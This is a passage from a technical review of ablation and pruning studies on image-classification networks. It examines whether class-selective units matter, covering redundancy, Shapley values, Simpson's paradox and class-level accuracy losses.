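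Training also affects how much a class depends on single units. Zhou and colleagues trained another version of the Places AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of its feature maps for each batch of training images. This version was 2 percent less accurate than the original, but for all the units in that layer, removing the unit caused a much smaller maximum drop in any class's accuracy. A network cannot rely on a bed unit that is missing half the time, so training with dropout favors spreading the information over many units. Far fewer units in the layer matched a visual concept.

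In the layer before it, which had no dropout, the largest drops in class accuracy became larger. Zhou and colleagues describe this as compensation. Their experiments with dropout and batch normalization show that removing one unit can do much more damage in one network than in another of similar accuracy. A figure like 23 points for "youth hostel" therefore applies to a particular trained network, not to the task of recognizing hostels.

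### A network with only twenty units in a layer

Damage to a class is much easier to notice in a small network with few classes. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a fully connected network, with 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, on MNIST's handwritten digits. It labeled 94.6 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. They then removed the units of the first hidden layer one at a time by setting their incoming weights to zero.

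| Unit removed | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on individual digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lose more than 80 points; 6 and 8 lose about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | the damage falls mainly on 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | the damage falls mainly on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect on any digit |

Unit 19 is the equivalent of the waterfall unit. The digit 1 makes up about 11 percent of the test images, so the drop in overall accuracy is about what the network would lose by failing on every 1 and no other digit. In a network with 365 classes, failing completely on one class would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points.

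Meyes and colleagues treat unit 19 as support for the 2018 finding because it is easy to interpret but no more important to overall accuracy than other units. Removing unit 12, which matters to many digits, reduces accuracy nearly four times as much as removing unit 19. Their network therefore shows the same pattern as the hypothetical narrow and broad units, and both losses are visible in overall accuracy.

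Removing unit 3 improved accuracy on the digit 5 but reduced overall accuracy by a quarter. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had made the network misclassify a few images of 5 because this let it classify many more images of other digits correctly. Across the layer, removing a single unit regularly corrected some digits that the intact network had mislabeled.

Four of the 20 units made hardly any difference when removed. Their incoming weights had barely changed from the random values they had before training. Meyes and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 further networks with 400 units in total, where removing a unit tended to lower overall accuracy more if the distribution of its weights had changed more during training. As with the weight norm in AlexNet, this change in the weights predicted the loss of overall accuracy without using any information about what the unit responds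 to.

On average across the same 20 networks, the digits 1 and 4 depended heavily on some units and hardly at all on others, while 2 depended more evenly on the whole layer, but this varied between networks. Removing two units together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined, which suggests that the units held duplicate information.

Meyes and colleagues also tested VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing groups of similar feature maps rather than single maps. The damage again differed between classes, and accuracy on some classes improved, especially when the groups were small and came from layers that mattered little overall. They then retrained the damaged network. With a quarter of the maps removed from one of its two most important layers, one pass through the training images brought it back to within one point of its original top-5 accuracy, which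 counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Researchers avoid this recovery by not retraining after an ablation.

### Pruned networks and the classes they lose

Overall accuracy also hides harm to individual classes when engineers prune networks for practical use. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet while gradually setting the smallest weights to zero. At each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks from random starting weights and compared them with 30 unpruned networks. For each class, they tested whether its accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy had.

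| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but 170 classes moved significantly away from the average, some above it and others below. The average loss was far larger than the average gain, so the harm fell on relatively few classes.

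The figures for light pruning need the same caution as the largest class drop. Hooker and colleagues counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large no more than 5 percent of the time. Among 1,000 classes, chance should produce about 50 significant results, not many fewer than the 68 found at 30 percent pruning. The results at 50 percent and above are far beyond what chance would produce. They also trained 30 networks at each pruning level, so their results don't depend on a single trained network, as each AlexNet drop does. But the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class, so some of the affected classes might be different with other images.

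This pruning removed individual weights throughout the network during training, so the remaining weights could adapt, unlike in an ablation. The results do not show that any unit is responsible for a class, but they do show that a nearly unchanged average accuracy is weak evidence that every class is unharmed.

Hooker and colleagues also identified the images for which the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the 30 intact ones. At 90 percent pruning, these were about 10 percent of the ImageNet test images. Even unpruned networks labeled only 39.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 76.8 percent of the whole test set.

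Eighty-five people examined a sample of 1,230 images and judged that 43.6 percent of the affected images required telling apart closely related categories, such as a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9 percent of the other images. The affected images were also more likely to show several objects or to have a wrong or inadequate label.

The same may be true of some large class drops after ablation. "Youth hostel" is easy to confuse with "bedroom" or "hotel room", so the network's scores for these labels may be close, and a modest loss of evidence could change many answers. The 23-point drop would then reflect how fragile the class is as well as how much unit 115 contributes to it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing other units, because a fragile class should lose accuracy after the removal of any of many different units, whereas a class that depends on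 the bed unit should lose it mainly when that unit is removed.

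## Duplicated information and the removal of units one at a time

Measuring damage class by class reveals losses that don't show up in overall accuracy. But if several units carry the same information, removing any one of them may not lower accuracy on any class, even if removing all of them would leave the network unable to recognize some class. Redundancy is therefore a second explanation for why selective units can look unimportant.

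### Four units that share a job

Suppose a network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. On a photograph of a bedroom, four units each add 1 to the score for "bedroom", while the next-best class, "hotel room", scores 2.5. With all four units, "bedroom" wins 4 to 2.5. It still wins 3 to 2.5 if any one unit is removed, but loses 2 to 2.5 if any two are removed.

Removing any one of the four units would not lower accuracy, so each would score zero in an experiment that removes units one at a time, even though the network mislabels the photograph without all four.

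Measuring the loss instead would reveal some of the damage. If these are the only two classes and the network applies a softmax to their scores, removing one unit lowers the probability of "bedroom" from 82 to 62 percent and raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.47. Removing two units raises the loss to 0.97. This is an increase of 0.77, compared with the 0.55 predicted by doubling the effect of removing one.

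Morcos and colleagues measured loss, so they could have detected units that share work in this way. But they would have missed complete duplication, where the next layer needs a signal from only one of the four units.

Zhou and colleagues removed units greedily, measuring each one after others had been removed, so their method could expose a group of units that carry the same information. But it would attribute the whole loss to the last unit removed from the group.

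### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a reward among players who earned it together. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to the units of a trained network. They treat the network's accuracy as the reward and calculate how much each unit adds to every possible subset of the other units:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

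Here $N$ is the set of all units, $V(S)$ is the accuracy when only the units in $S$ are working, and $\phi_i$ is the value of unit $i$. The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of subsets of the same size as $S$. The formula therefore averages the unit's contribution over all subsets of each size, then averages over the sizes.

For the bedroom photograph, $V$ is 1 if the network gives the right label and 0 if it does not. The table covers one of the four units.

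| Other units working | Subsets of this size | "Bedroom" score without and with the unit | Contribution of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 and 4 | 0 |

The unit changes the label only when exactly two others are working. Its value is the average of the last column, (0 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4, or one quarter. The other three units have the same value, so the four values add up to the full reward of 1. Removing units one at a time measures only the bottom row, where the effect is 0.

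A low Shapley value still does not show that a unit's information is unimportant. If 40 units instead of four carried the same information, and any one of them was enough to raise the score by 1, each would have a value of 1/40, because the credit is divided equally among the copies.

### A few units that a large network cannot do without

Calculating exact values for a large network would require testing far too many subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate them by removing units in many random orders and averaging the drop in accuracy when each unit is removed. They stop a sequence once accuracy falls below a threshold and count the remaining units in that order as contributing nothing. In Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 feature maps before its output layer, removing about a tenth of the maps at random destroys performance. The values therefore mostly reflect how much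 a unit matters when up to about a tenth of the maps are already missing.

The values were calculated on half of ImageNet's validation images, and the effect of removal was tested on the other half. Removing the ten feature maps with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 percent. Removing 20 random maps did not change accuracy. Because the test images were separate, the drop can't be explained by units that only happened to look important on the images used to calculate the values.

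Duplication is therefore far from complete even in a large network, since the other 99.9 percent or so of the maps could not make up for the loss of these twenty. Many of the most valuable maps are in early layers, where the highest-valued ones respond to simple colors and textures, such as black, white or vertical stripes. This fits the 2018 finding that early layers matter most, but Ghorbani and Zou did not compare the values with class selectivity.

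They also searched for maps that matter to one class, using the network's accuracy on that class as the reward. For "carousel", removing the ten highest-ranked maps left accuracy on the class at 20 percent, and removing 20 left it at 8 percent. For the four classes they present, removing the maps ranked highest by this search did more damage than removing those ranked highest by their individual effects, as redundancy would predict.

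Overall accuracy stayed about the same after these removals, partly because the search excluded the 20% of maps that contributed most to it. Each class had only 25 images for choosing the maps and 25 for testing them, so the percentages are rough.

Ghorbani and Zou replaced each map's output with its mean rather than with zero, so the size of the damage may depend partly on that choice. They also trained SqueezeNet, a smaller network, to classify faces by gender, and used it to test dropout, which switches off random feature maps throughout training. Dropout made the network better at withstanding the loss of its most valuable maps, presumably because it encouraged duplication, but removing the 30 most valuable still destroyed its performance.

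### Removing units in order of selectivity

The Shapley value measures a unit's importance regardless of what the unit responds to. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) examine whether selectivity predicts importance. They rank the units by a property, remove them cumulatively from either end of the ranking, and compare the damage with that from removing units in random order. They avoid removing units one at a time because redundancy can hide the effect of removing a single unit.

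They trained fully connected networks on three collections of small images. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, had two hidden layers of 100 units. The network for CIFAR-10 had four hidden layers, of 250, 500, 250 and 500 units. They averaged the results over networks with different random starting weights, using 50 networks for each of the first two collections and 35 for CIFAR-10.

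Two of the properties they used bear on the 2018 finding. The first is mutual information, which Morcos and colleagues also tried. The second, which they call Kullback–Leibler selectivity, measures how far the distribution of a unit's outputs on one class departs from its distribution on all classes, and takes the class with the largest departure:

$$\max_{y} D_{KL}\big(P(T \mid Y=y)\,\|\,P(T)\big)$$

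Here $T$ is the unit's output, which they reduce to active or inactive, and $Y$ is the class. With ten equally common classes, a unit active only on cats scores about 3.3 bits on this measure, and a unit active on five animal classes scores 1 bit. The order is reversed for mutual information, which is 0.47 bits for the cat unit and 1 bit for the animal unit.

When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, neither a unit's information nor its selectivity was a good guide to its importance. Removing the units with the least information first did more damage than removing units at random, slightly more in some networks and much more in those trained with dropout. Removing the least selective units first did slightly less damage than random removal on MNIST, but this did not hold in other experiments, such as those on FashionMNIST.

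Within single layers, however, removing the most informative or most selective units generally did more damage than removing random ones in ReLU networks, whose units turn negative sums into zero. Removing the least informative units generally did less. There were exceptions, such as the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, where removing the least selective units first did more damage than random removal.

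Redundancy also differed considerably between layers of the CIFAR-10 network. In its third hidden layer, about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others had almost no effect. In the fourth layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units to produce the same failure, although 100 of those units were enough for full performance, so a unit in that group could be very informative and still be dispensable.

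Units can also be informative only in combination, which Amjad and colleagues call synergy. Suppose two units are each active on half the images, and the class is A when exactly one of them is active and B otherwise. Each unit alone has zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it. Removing either would therefore reduce the network to guessing, even though each looks uninformative when measured alone.

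### How combining layers can reverse a relationship

Amjad and colleagues attribute the difference between their two results to selectivity and information increasing with depth. When units are ranked by information across the whole network, the lowest-ranked are mostly in the first layer. Removing them deprives the second layer of the general features it uses to build its own, so accuracy collapses even if the least informative units within each layer are the least important ones there.

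A hypothetical network with three units in each of two layers shows the effect in numbers.

| Layer | Selectivity of its three units | Damage from removing each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Second | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, removing a more selective unit always does more damage, so the rank correlation between selectivity and damage is 1. Across all six units it is −0.54, because the units in the second layer are more selective but removing them does less damage. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

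Combining layers can therefore produce a negative correlation overall from positive ones within each layer, but this does not fully explain the 2018 finding. Morcos and colleagues also analyzed each layer separately and found a negative relationship in early layers and none in later ones. If the paradox were the whole explanation, the relationships within layers should have been positive.

The remaining disagreement may come from differences between the networks. The two convolutional networks in the 2018 experiments used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relationship within layers when they added batch normalization to their own networks. They suggest that combining it with dropout may increase redundancy. Their results were also unclear for networks with sigmoid units, whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1, and they tested no convolutional networks. They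 removed units cumulatively and measured classification error, whereas the 2018 experiment removed single units and measured loss.

### Whether other units could replace a selective one

Redundancy would explain the negative relationship in early layers if selective units there were easier to replace than others. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, tested this without removing any units. For each unit, they generated an image that activates it strongly while keeping the average activation of the rest of its layer low. The unit's score is the share of units in the layer that respond to this image more strongly than it does, so if 32 of 128 units do, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means that no other unit responds more strongly, and Chen and colleagues interpret such a unit as irreplaceable.

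In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the more selective a unit was, the higher its score, so selective units appeared easier to replace. This relationship was strongest in the first layers and weakened with depth, roughly as the negative relationship did in the 2018 experiments. In VGG16 trained on the same images, selective units were again more replaceable in the first layers, but nearly all units in deep layers had low scores.

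The ImageNet results did not follow this pattern. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between selectivity and replaceability in VGG16 trained on ImageNet, and the figures varied irregularly across layers. Morcos and colleagues had traced most of the negative relationship to early layers in their ImageNet network too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and leave it for further work.

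Their result for early layers also differs from that of Amjad and colleagues, who found that removing the most selective units of a first layer did the most damage. Fully connected and convolutional networks may differ in this respect. In a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found nearly the same score for all units, so selectivity could not predict which ones were replaceable.

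The score measures redundancy only indirectly. A unit that responds strongly to a generated image may simply have large activations on most images, and it may not carry the same information as the unit it is supposed to replace. Even if it does, the next layer may not use that information in the same way. Testing whether one unit can replace another requires removing units, both one at a time and in groups.

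### When removing a selective unit improves the result

Redundancy can explain why removing a unit does no harm, but not why it would help. If four bed units carry the same information, removing one leaves the network performing as well as before or worse. But Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found many selective units whose removal slightly improved the network's performance.

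One study removed single units from two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each in AlexNet and VGG-19, both trained on ImageNet. It measured selectivity with an index like the 2018 one, but calculated from five images per class. In the first of the two layers, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In the second it was about −0.1 for both. These negative correlations appear within single layers, so combining layers cannot have produced them.

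In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 597 of the roughly 2,048 units with above-median selectivity lowered the overall loss when removed. Kanda and colleagues found that removing such a unit raised the loss on its preferred class and lowered it on the other classes. They found the same pattern in VGG-19.

The other classes improved partly because the units were chosen for lowering the total loss when removed. Since 999 of the 1,000 classes count as "other", those classes almost had to improve. The damage to the preferred class is more informative, because the selection did not require it. It also shows that duplicates did not fully replace the removed units on that class.

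Interference is a better explanation than redundancy. A selective unit can give false evidence for its own class on images of other classes, as when a bed unit responds to a sofa. Here, removing the unit produces small gains on many classes that together outweigh the loss on one.

The effects were tiny, however. Removing Kanda and colleagues' example of a selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051 percent, while removing their unselective example raised it by 0.293 percent. They tested only the five images from each class that AlexNet recognized best. It already labeled 99.4 percent of these correctly, so the "improved classification" in the title means greater confidence in the right labels rather than more right answers. It is uncertain whether removal would help on harder images.

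The results also do not imply that a network would be better without selective units. When Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once, networks that kept a mixture of selective and unselective units performed better than networks that kept only one kind.

Other experiments show larger gains from removing harmful units. Ghorbani and Zou calculated Shapley values for the face classifier's feature maps, using its accuracy on a collection balanced by gender and skin color, then removed the maps with the most negative values. On images they had not used to choose the maps, accuracy for the faces of black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 percent. They chose maps that lowered accuracy, regardless of what those maps responded to, so the result supports interference but is not evidence about selectivity.

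### Removing weights and retraining the rest

Retraining a network after removing part of it tests whether the rest can learn to do without that part. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) applies this test to individual weights, which it calls neurons, rather than to whole units. Removing one weight cuts a single connection and leaves the unit in place.

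The study trained LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes from ImageNet. It ranked all the weights in each network by absolute value and divided them into ten equal bands. It then set one band at a time to zero, held it there, and retrained the remaining weights for 20 passes through the training images.

The networks recovered after losing any band except the one with the largest weights, and some ended up more accurate than before. Without the top band, both ResNets stayed at about 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance, while LeNet-5 lost much of its accuracy but stayed above chance. Dividing the top band more finely showed that the lasting damage in the ResNets came from losing a narrow group around the largest 0.1 percent of weights. The networks recovered almost fully from losing other parts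 of the top band.

Recovery after retraining shows that the remaining weights could learn the missing function, but not that they already carried it. This also applies to the VGG-19 network that Meyes and colleagues restored almost fully with one pass of retraining. Duplicated information protects a network without any retraining. So does self-repair, in which later parts of the network change their output and make up for some of the loss.

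The study also ranked weights by the accuracy lost when each was removed alone. On CIFAR-10, the top tenth of that ranking and the top tenth by size shared only about a quarter of their weights, compared with about a tenth expected for unrelated rankings. According to the study, removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, so this comparison is most reliable for LeNet-5. The same difficulty led Amjad and colleagues to remove units cumulatively.

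It is unclear why the networks did not recover from losing their largest weights. The study suggests that removing these weights may take away much of the network's capacity. But every band contains the same number of weights, and an untrained ResNet also starts at the level of guessing and still learns the task. Training may instead have become stuck, in which case longer retraining or different settings might have helped the networks recover. The study reports no variation between runs, and its abstract says that accuracy stays 10 to 20 percent below the original, which does not match the collapse to guessing in its results.

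## The twenty units behind the class "ski resort"

In 2020, Bau and colleagues studied how much of a layer a trained VGG-16 needs to recognize a single class, without retraining the network. The network chooses among the 365 scene classes of Places and labels 53.3 percent of the validation images correctly. They studied the last of its 13 convolutional layers, which has 512 units.

For each class, Bau and colleagues set the units in the layer to zero one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy on that class fell. They then removed a group of units at once from the top or bottom of the ranking. The top four units for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

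They ranked the units on training images, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on validation images, so a unit that looked important only by chance would lose its advantage in the second step. Ranking on training images can also be less noisy, because Places has about 4,900 training images per class and only 100 validation images.

### A measure on which guessing scores 50 percent

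Only one validation image in 365 shows a ski resort. If the test were simply whether the network can tell ski resorts from other scenes, a network that never gave the label "ski resort" would be right 99.7 percent of the time. Bau and colleagues therefore used a balanced two-way measure, which gives the ski resorts as much weight as all the other scenes together. Balanced accuracy normally means the average of two rates:

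$$\text{two-way accuracy} = \frac{\text{hit rate} + \text{correct-rejection rate}}{2}$$

The hit rate is the share of ski resort images that the network labels "ski resort". The correct-rejection rate is the share of all other images that it labels as something else. A network that never gives the label scores 50, with rates of 0 and 100 percent, and so does one that always gives it, with the rates reversed.

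Bau and colleagues do not give a formula in the main text, so the hit rates below rest on the assumption that they used this usual definition and counted an image as a hit only if the network ranked "ski resort" first among the 365 labels. The intact network mislabels 46.7 percent of images, but it spreads those errors over 365 labels, so on average it wrongly gives any one label to only about 0.13 percent of the images from other classes. The correct-rejection rate is therefore close to 100 percent, and the hit rate is roughly twice the two-way accuracy, minus 100 percentage points.

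| Units removed | Two-way accuracy on "ski resort" | Approximate hit rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 63% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | 28% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 7% | 52.6% |
| the 492 least important | 77.7% | cannot be inferred | 2.1% |
| (guessing) | 50% | – | 0.27% |

With the top four units removed, less than 1 percent of the layer, the network recognizes fewer than half of the ski resorts it recognized before. With the top 20 removed, it recognizes almost none.

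A loss on the two-way scale is about half the size of the same loss in ordinary class accuracy. The 17.4 points lost by removing the first four units correspond to about 35 points of class accuracy, and the 27.9 points lost by removing all 20 to about 56. This is similar to the result in AlexNet, where Zhou and colleagues removed ten units for each class and accuracy on the class fell by more than 40 points.

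The results for "ski resort" are typical. When Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced two-way accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0 percent, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 6 percent. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 3.7 for "ski resort".

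### What the network can do with only twenty units

The hit rate cannot be worked out from the result for the 492 least important units, because the correct-rejection rate may have fallen far. With most of the layer removed, the network has lost its evidence for most other labels and may label many other images "ski resort". So the result suggests, but does not establish, that the top 20 units are nearly enough to recognize a ski resort.

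A network could score 77.7 percent by labeling 55.4 percent of the ski resorts correctly and never giving that label to another scene. It could also get that score by labeling 80 percent of the ski resorts correctly while giving the label to 24.6 percent of all other images. In the second case, among the 36,500 validation images, the network would label 80 ski resorts correctly and mislabel nearly 9,000 other scenes as ski resorts, so the label would be right less than 1 percent of the time. The damaged network's overall accuracy fell to 2.1 percent, so it gives almost every image the wrong label, but that figure doesn't show how often the wrong label is "ski resort".

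The 20 units carry information that separates ski resorts from most other scenes, since a network without such information would score 50%. But they may not be enough to name a ski resort correctly in practice.

Bau and colleagues also found that removing some of the least important units can raise accuracy on a class. This could happen in the same way as in the experiments of Kanda and colleagues, if some of these units support a rival label such as "ski slope". The two-way measure makes such gains easier to obtain, because finding one more ski resort counts as much as correctly rejecting 364 other images. So removing the evidence for rival labels can raise the score even if the network makes many more mistakes in total.

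### The other classes that use the same units

Removing the 20 most important units for "ski resort" lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so the drop adds up to about 256 points across them. No class can lose more than 100 points, and "ski resort" probably lost about 56, so other classes must have lost about 200 in total. Rounding in the published figures could put the sum anywhere from about 220 to 290, but other classes would still account for most of it. The losses may be larger if some classes gained accuracy.

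With only those 20 units left, the network also does better on other classes than one might expect. Its overall accuracy of 2.1 percent is about 770 percentage points summed over the classes, and "ski resort" can account for at most 100 of them. The rest must come from other scenes that the same units help the network recognize, perhaps snowy or mountainous ones.

Classes have to share important units. Listing the 20 most important units for each class gives 7,300 entries drawn from only 512 units, so the average unit appears on the lists of about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues found that each class relies on a different combination of units, and that a class's important units are mostly ones whose activity rises when that class is more likely. Switching them off therefore mainly removes evidence for the class.

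The twenty units behind a class are the ones that the class depends on most in this layer, but few of them can belong to that class alone.

### Selective for snow without being selective for ski resorts

For each unit, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which it was among the four most important units. They compared this count with the unit's concept match, the overlap between its active regions and an object or material. Units that were important to many classes matched concepts better than units that were important to one class or none.

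The snow unit, like the sky unit described earlier, can match its concept well without being tied to one class. By the formula for idealized units given earlier, a snow unit that responds equally to ten of the 365 classes would have a class selectivity index of 0.95, while a tree unit that responds equally to 150 outdoor classes would have an index of only 0.42, even if both matched their concepts perfectly. An experimenter who removed units in order of this index, highest first, would therefore tend to remove the tree unit late, although a tree unit is among the four that matter most to ski resorts.

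In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) describes another unit in the same layer of VGG-16, which responds to people wearing hats. Removing it lowers accuracy on "baseball field" and "construction site", two scenes with little in common apart from the caps and helmets. The automatic concept match labels the unit "person top", meaning the upper part of a person, because that was the closest description available, but a person looking at the images can be more precise.

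The relationship between serving many classes and matching a concept may come partly from how the match is calculated. In the 2020 work, each unit's marked regions cover about 1 percent of the total image area. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to an object that appears in only one of the 365 classes and fills a tenth of each image in that class. The object covers about 0.027 percent of the total area, so even if all of it lies inside the marked regions, the match cannot exceed roughly 0.03, which is below the 0.04 threshold that Bau and colleagues use. A unit that detects something peculiar to one scene can therefore look hard to interpret because its object is rare.

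The relationship may still reflect a real effect. A unit that helps with many scenes has to respond to something they share, which is mostly objects and materials, while a unit that helps with only one scene can respond to any mixture of patterns that distinguishes that scene from others. The comparison in Bau and colleagues' paper can't separate this explanation from the effect of rarity.

### An attack that changes the same units

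Bau and colleagues also checked the ranking without removing any units. They used adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm makes imperceptible changes to an image until the network gives it a wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

In one example, the network correctly labels a picture as a ski resort, but labels it as a bedroom after the attack. The attack reduced the activity of the snow, mountain, house and tree units. It also raised the activity of the units most important to "bedroom", which respond to beds, people's heads and sofas, in places where the picture contained none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images with various target labels, the units whose peak activity changed most were those that the ablations had ranked as most important to the original or target class.

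The attack algorithm had no access to the ranking, so this result separately supports the claim that the ranked units carry much of the network's evidence for a class. The result is less surprising because an attack has to change the scores of two classes, and all the information from the earlier layers reaches those scores through this layer. The units with the most influence on the two scores are therefore the obvious ones to change.

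### Choosing units by their damage and naming them afterwards

The main objection to using these results against the 2018 finding is that the two studies worked in opposite orders and answered different questions, so neither answer settles the other. Bau and colleagues first found the units whose removal did the most damage to a class and then looked up what those units respond to, whereas Morcos and colleagues first measured selectivity and then looked at the damage.

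Suppose that 100 of the 512 units in a layer are clear concept detectors, and that these include the four most important units for ski resorts. The other 96 detectors may do nothing for ski resorts, and some may do nothing for any class. A researcher who removed one of the 100 detectors at random would then usually see no effect on ski resorts, and could reasonably report that selective units are unimportant to that class. Another researcher who looked only at the four most important units would find that all of them are selective, and both findings would be correct.

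The labels are also weaker evidence than they look. Bau and colleagues scored each unit against 1,825 concepts and named it after the best match, so every unit gets a name, however poor the match. Snow and mountains are convincing for a ski resort, but houses and trees appear in many scenes, and several other names would have been easy to justify. A better test would choose in advance the concepts that should matter to each class, then count how often they appear among the important units.

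This criticism applies less to the comparison of concept match with the number of classes served, because that comparison covers the whole layer instead of a few units picked for their effect. But it relies on a ranking, which gives every class four top units even if removing them does little harm. It also doesn't test class selectivity, only concept match. The earlier test by Zhou and colleagues is more relevant. It used a unit's properties to predict which class would be damaged most by removing the unit, and succeeded for fewer than 40 percent of units.

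In his thesis, Bau calls the evidence from removing a classifier's units "circumstantial", because nobody can directly check what a classifier perceives once a unit is gone. If accuracy on baseball fields falls after the hat unit is removed, the network may have stopped detecting hats, or it may have lost some other signal that the unit also carried. This was one reason he turned to networks that generate images, where he and his colleagues could choose units by how well they matched a concept and then look at the result.

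### Choosing units by selectivity first

Hayne and colleagues avoided the objection because they chose their units by selectivity and activity before removing any. They reviewed earlier ablation studies and concluded that removing the units most selective for a class does not consistently make the network worse at recognizing it. Their own experiment, described earlier, suggests a reason. Among the highly selective groups, mainly the most active one did large damage when removed. Setting a unit to zero changes the next layer's input by the unit's activation times its outgoing weight, so removing a barely active unit has little effect.

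Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to identify the class from the activations of a group of units. The probes did well both on the groups most selective for the class and on groups that responded more strongly to other classes, since low activity can be as informative as high activity. Yet removing these groups did not affect the network's ability to identify the class. Setting a unit to zero changes little if it is already near zero on the class's images. A probe can therefore identify a class from units that the network, judged by this kind of ablation, does not need to recognize that class.

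The damage varied a good deal between classes. The group whose removal made "bookcase" fall nearly 300 places was in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. "Junco", a kind of bird, fell no more than 60 places whichever group was removed, in any layer, and the most damaging group was in the last layer before the output. A search limited to one layer, like the one for ski resorts, can therefore miss the units that matter most to some classes. The pattern was less clear in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, where removing several other groups also did substantial damage, and in MobileNetV2 very active units mattered consistently.

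These figures are hard to compare with those for VGG-16. Hayne and colleagues removed a sixteenth of a layer at a time, which would be 32 units in a layer of 512. They measured how many places the correct label fell in the ranking, so a fall from first to second, which changes the network's answer, counts far less than a fall from 300th to 600th, when the answer was already wrong. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet but only eight in each of the other three networks. Because they measured selectivity as a difference between average activations, rather than as a ratio like the class selectivity index, their most selective units already tended to be fairly active.

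## Networks trained to have few selective units

The ablation experiments described so far cannot show whether a network had to learn the units they remove, as Leavitt and Morcos point out. Their objection separates three questions that are easy to run together:

| Question | Removing units after training | Changing selectivity during training |
|---|---|---|
| Does this trained network use this unit? | answers it, for the images tested | does not answer it |
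| Do networks have to learn selective units to perform well? | does not answer it | answers it |
| Would a network do better with more selective units, or with fewer? | does not answer it | answers it |

Training a network to have few selective units and removing a unit from a trained network can give different answers without contradicting each other. Suppose one network has a single unit that detects beds, another spreads the same information over 40 units, and both recognize half of all bedrooms. The second network shows that a classifier doesn't need a bed unit, but the first may still fail on bedrooms when a researcher removes its bed unit.

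### Adding selectivity to the loss

To change selectivity directly, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that training reduces:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The sum is the usual cross-entropy, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability the network gives class $c$. The new quantity, $\mu_{SI}$, is the network's mean class selectivity index. Leavitt and Morcos average the index over the units of each layer and then over the layers, so that the late layers, which have more units, do not dominate. They leave out the output layer because its units are the class scores and have to be selective.

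If $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity adds to the loss and training pushes it down. If $\alpha$ is positive, training pushes selectivity up, and at zero the network trains as usual. The size of $\alpha$ sets how much selectivity counts relative to cross-entropy. At $\alpha = -1$, cutting the mean index from 0.35 to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13, a mild incentive in a task with 200 classes, where random guessing gives a cross-entropy of about 5.3. At $\alpha = -30$, the same cut would lower the loss by 3.9.

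The same training procedure can reduce cross-entropy and selectivity together because the selectivity index changes smoothly with the network's weights. If selective units harm a network, as Morcos and colleagues had suggested in 2018, accuracy should rise as selectivity falls. Accuracy should fall if networks need selective units, and stay the same if selectivity is only a by-product of training.

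### Accuracy with less selectivity

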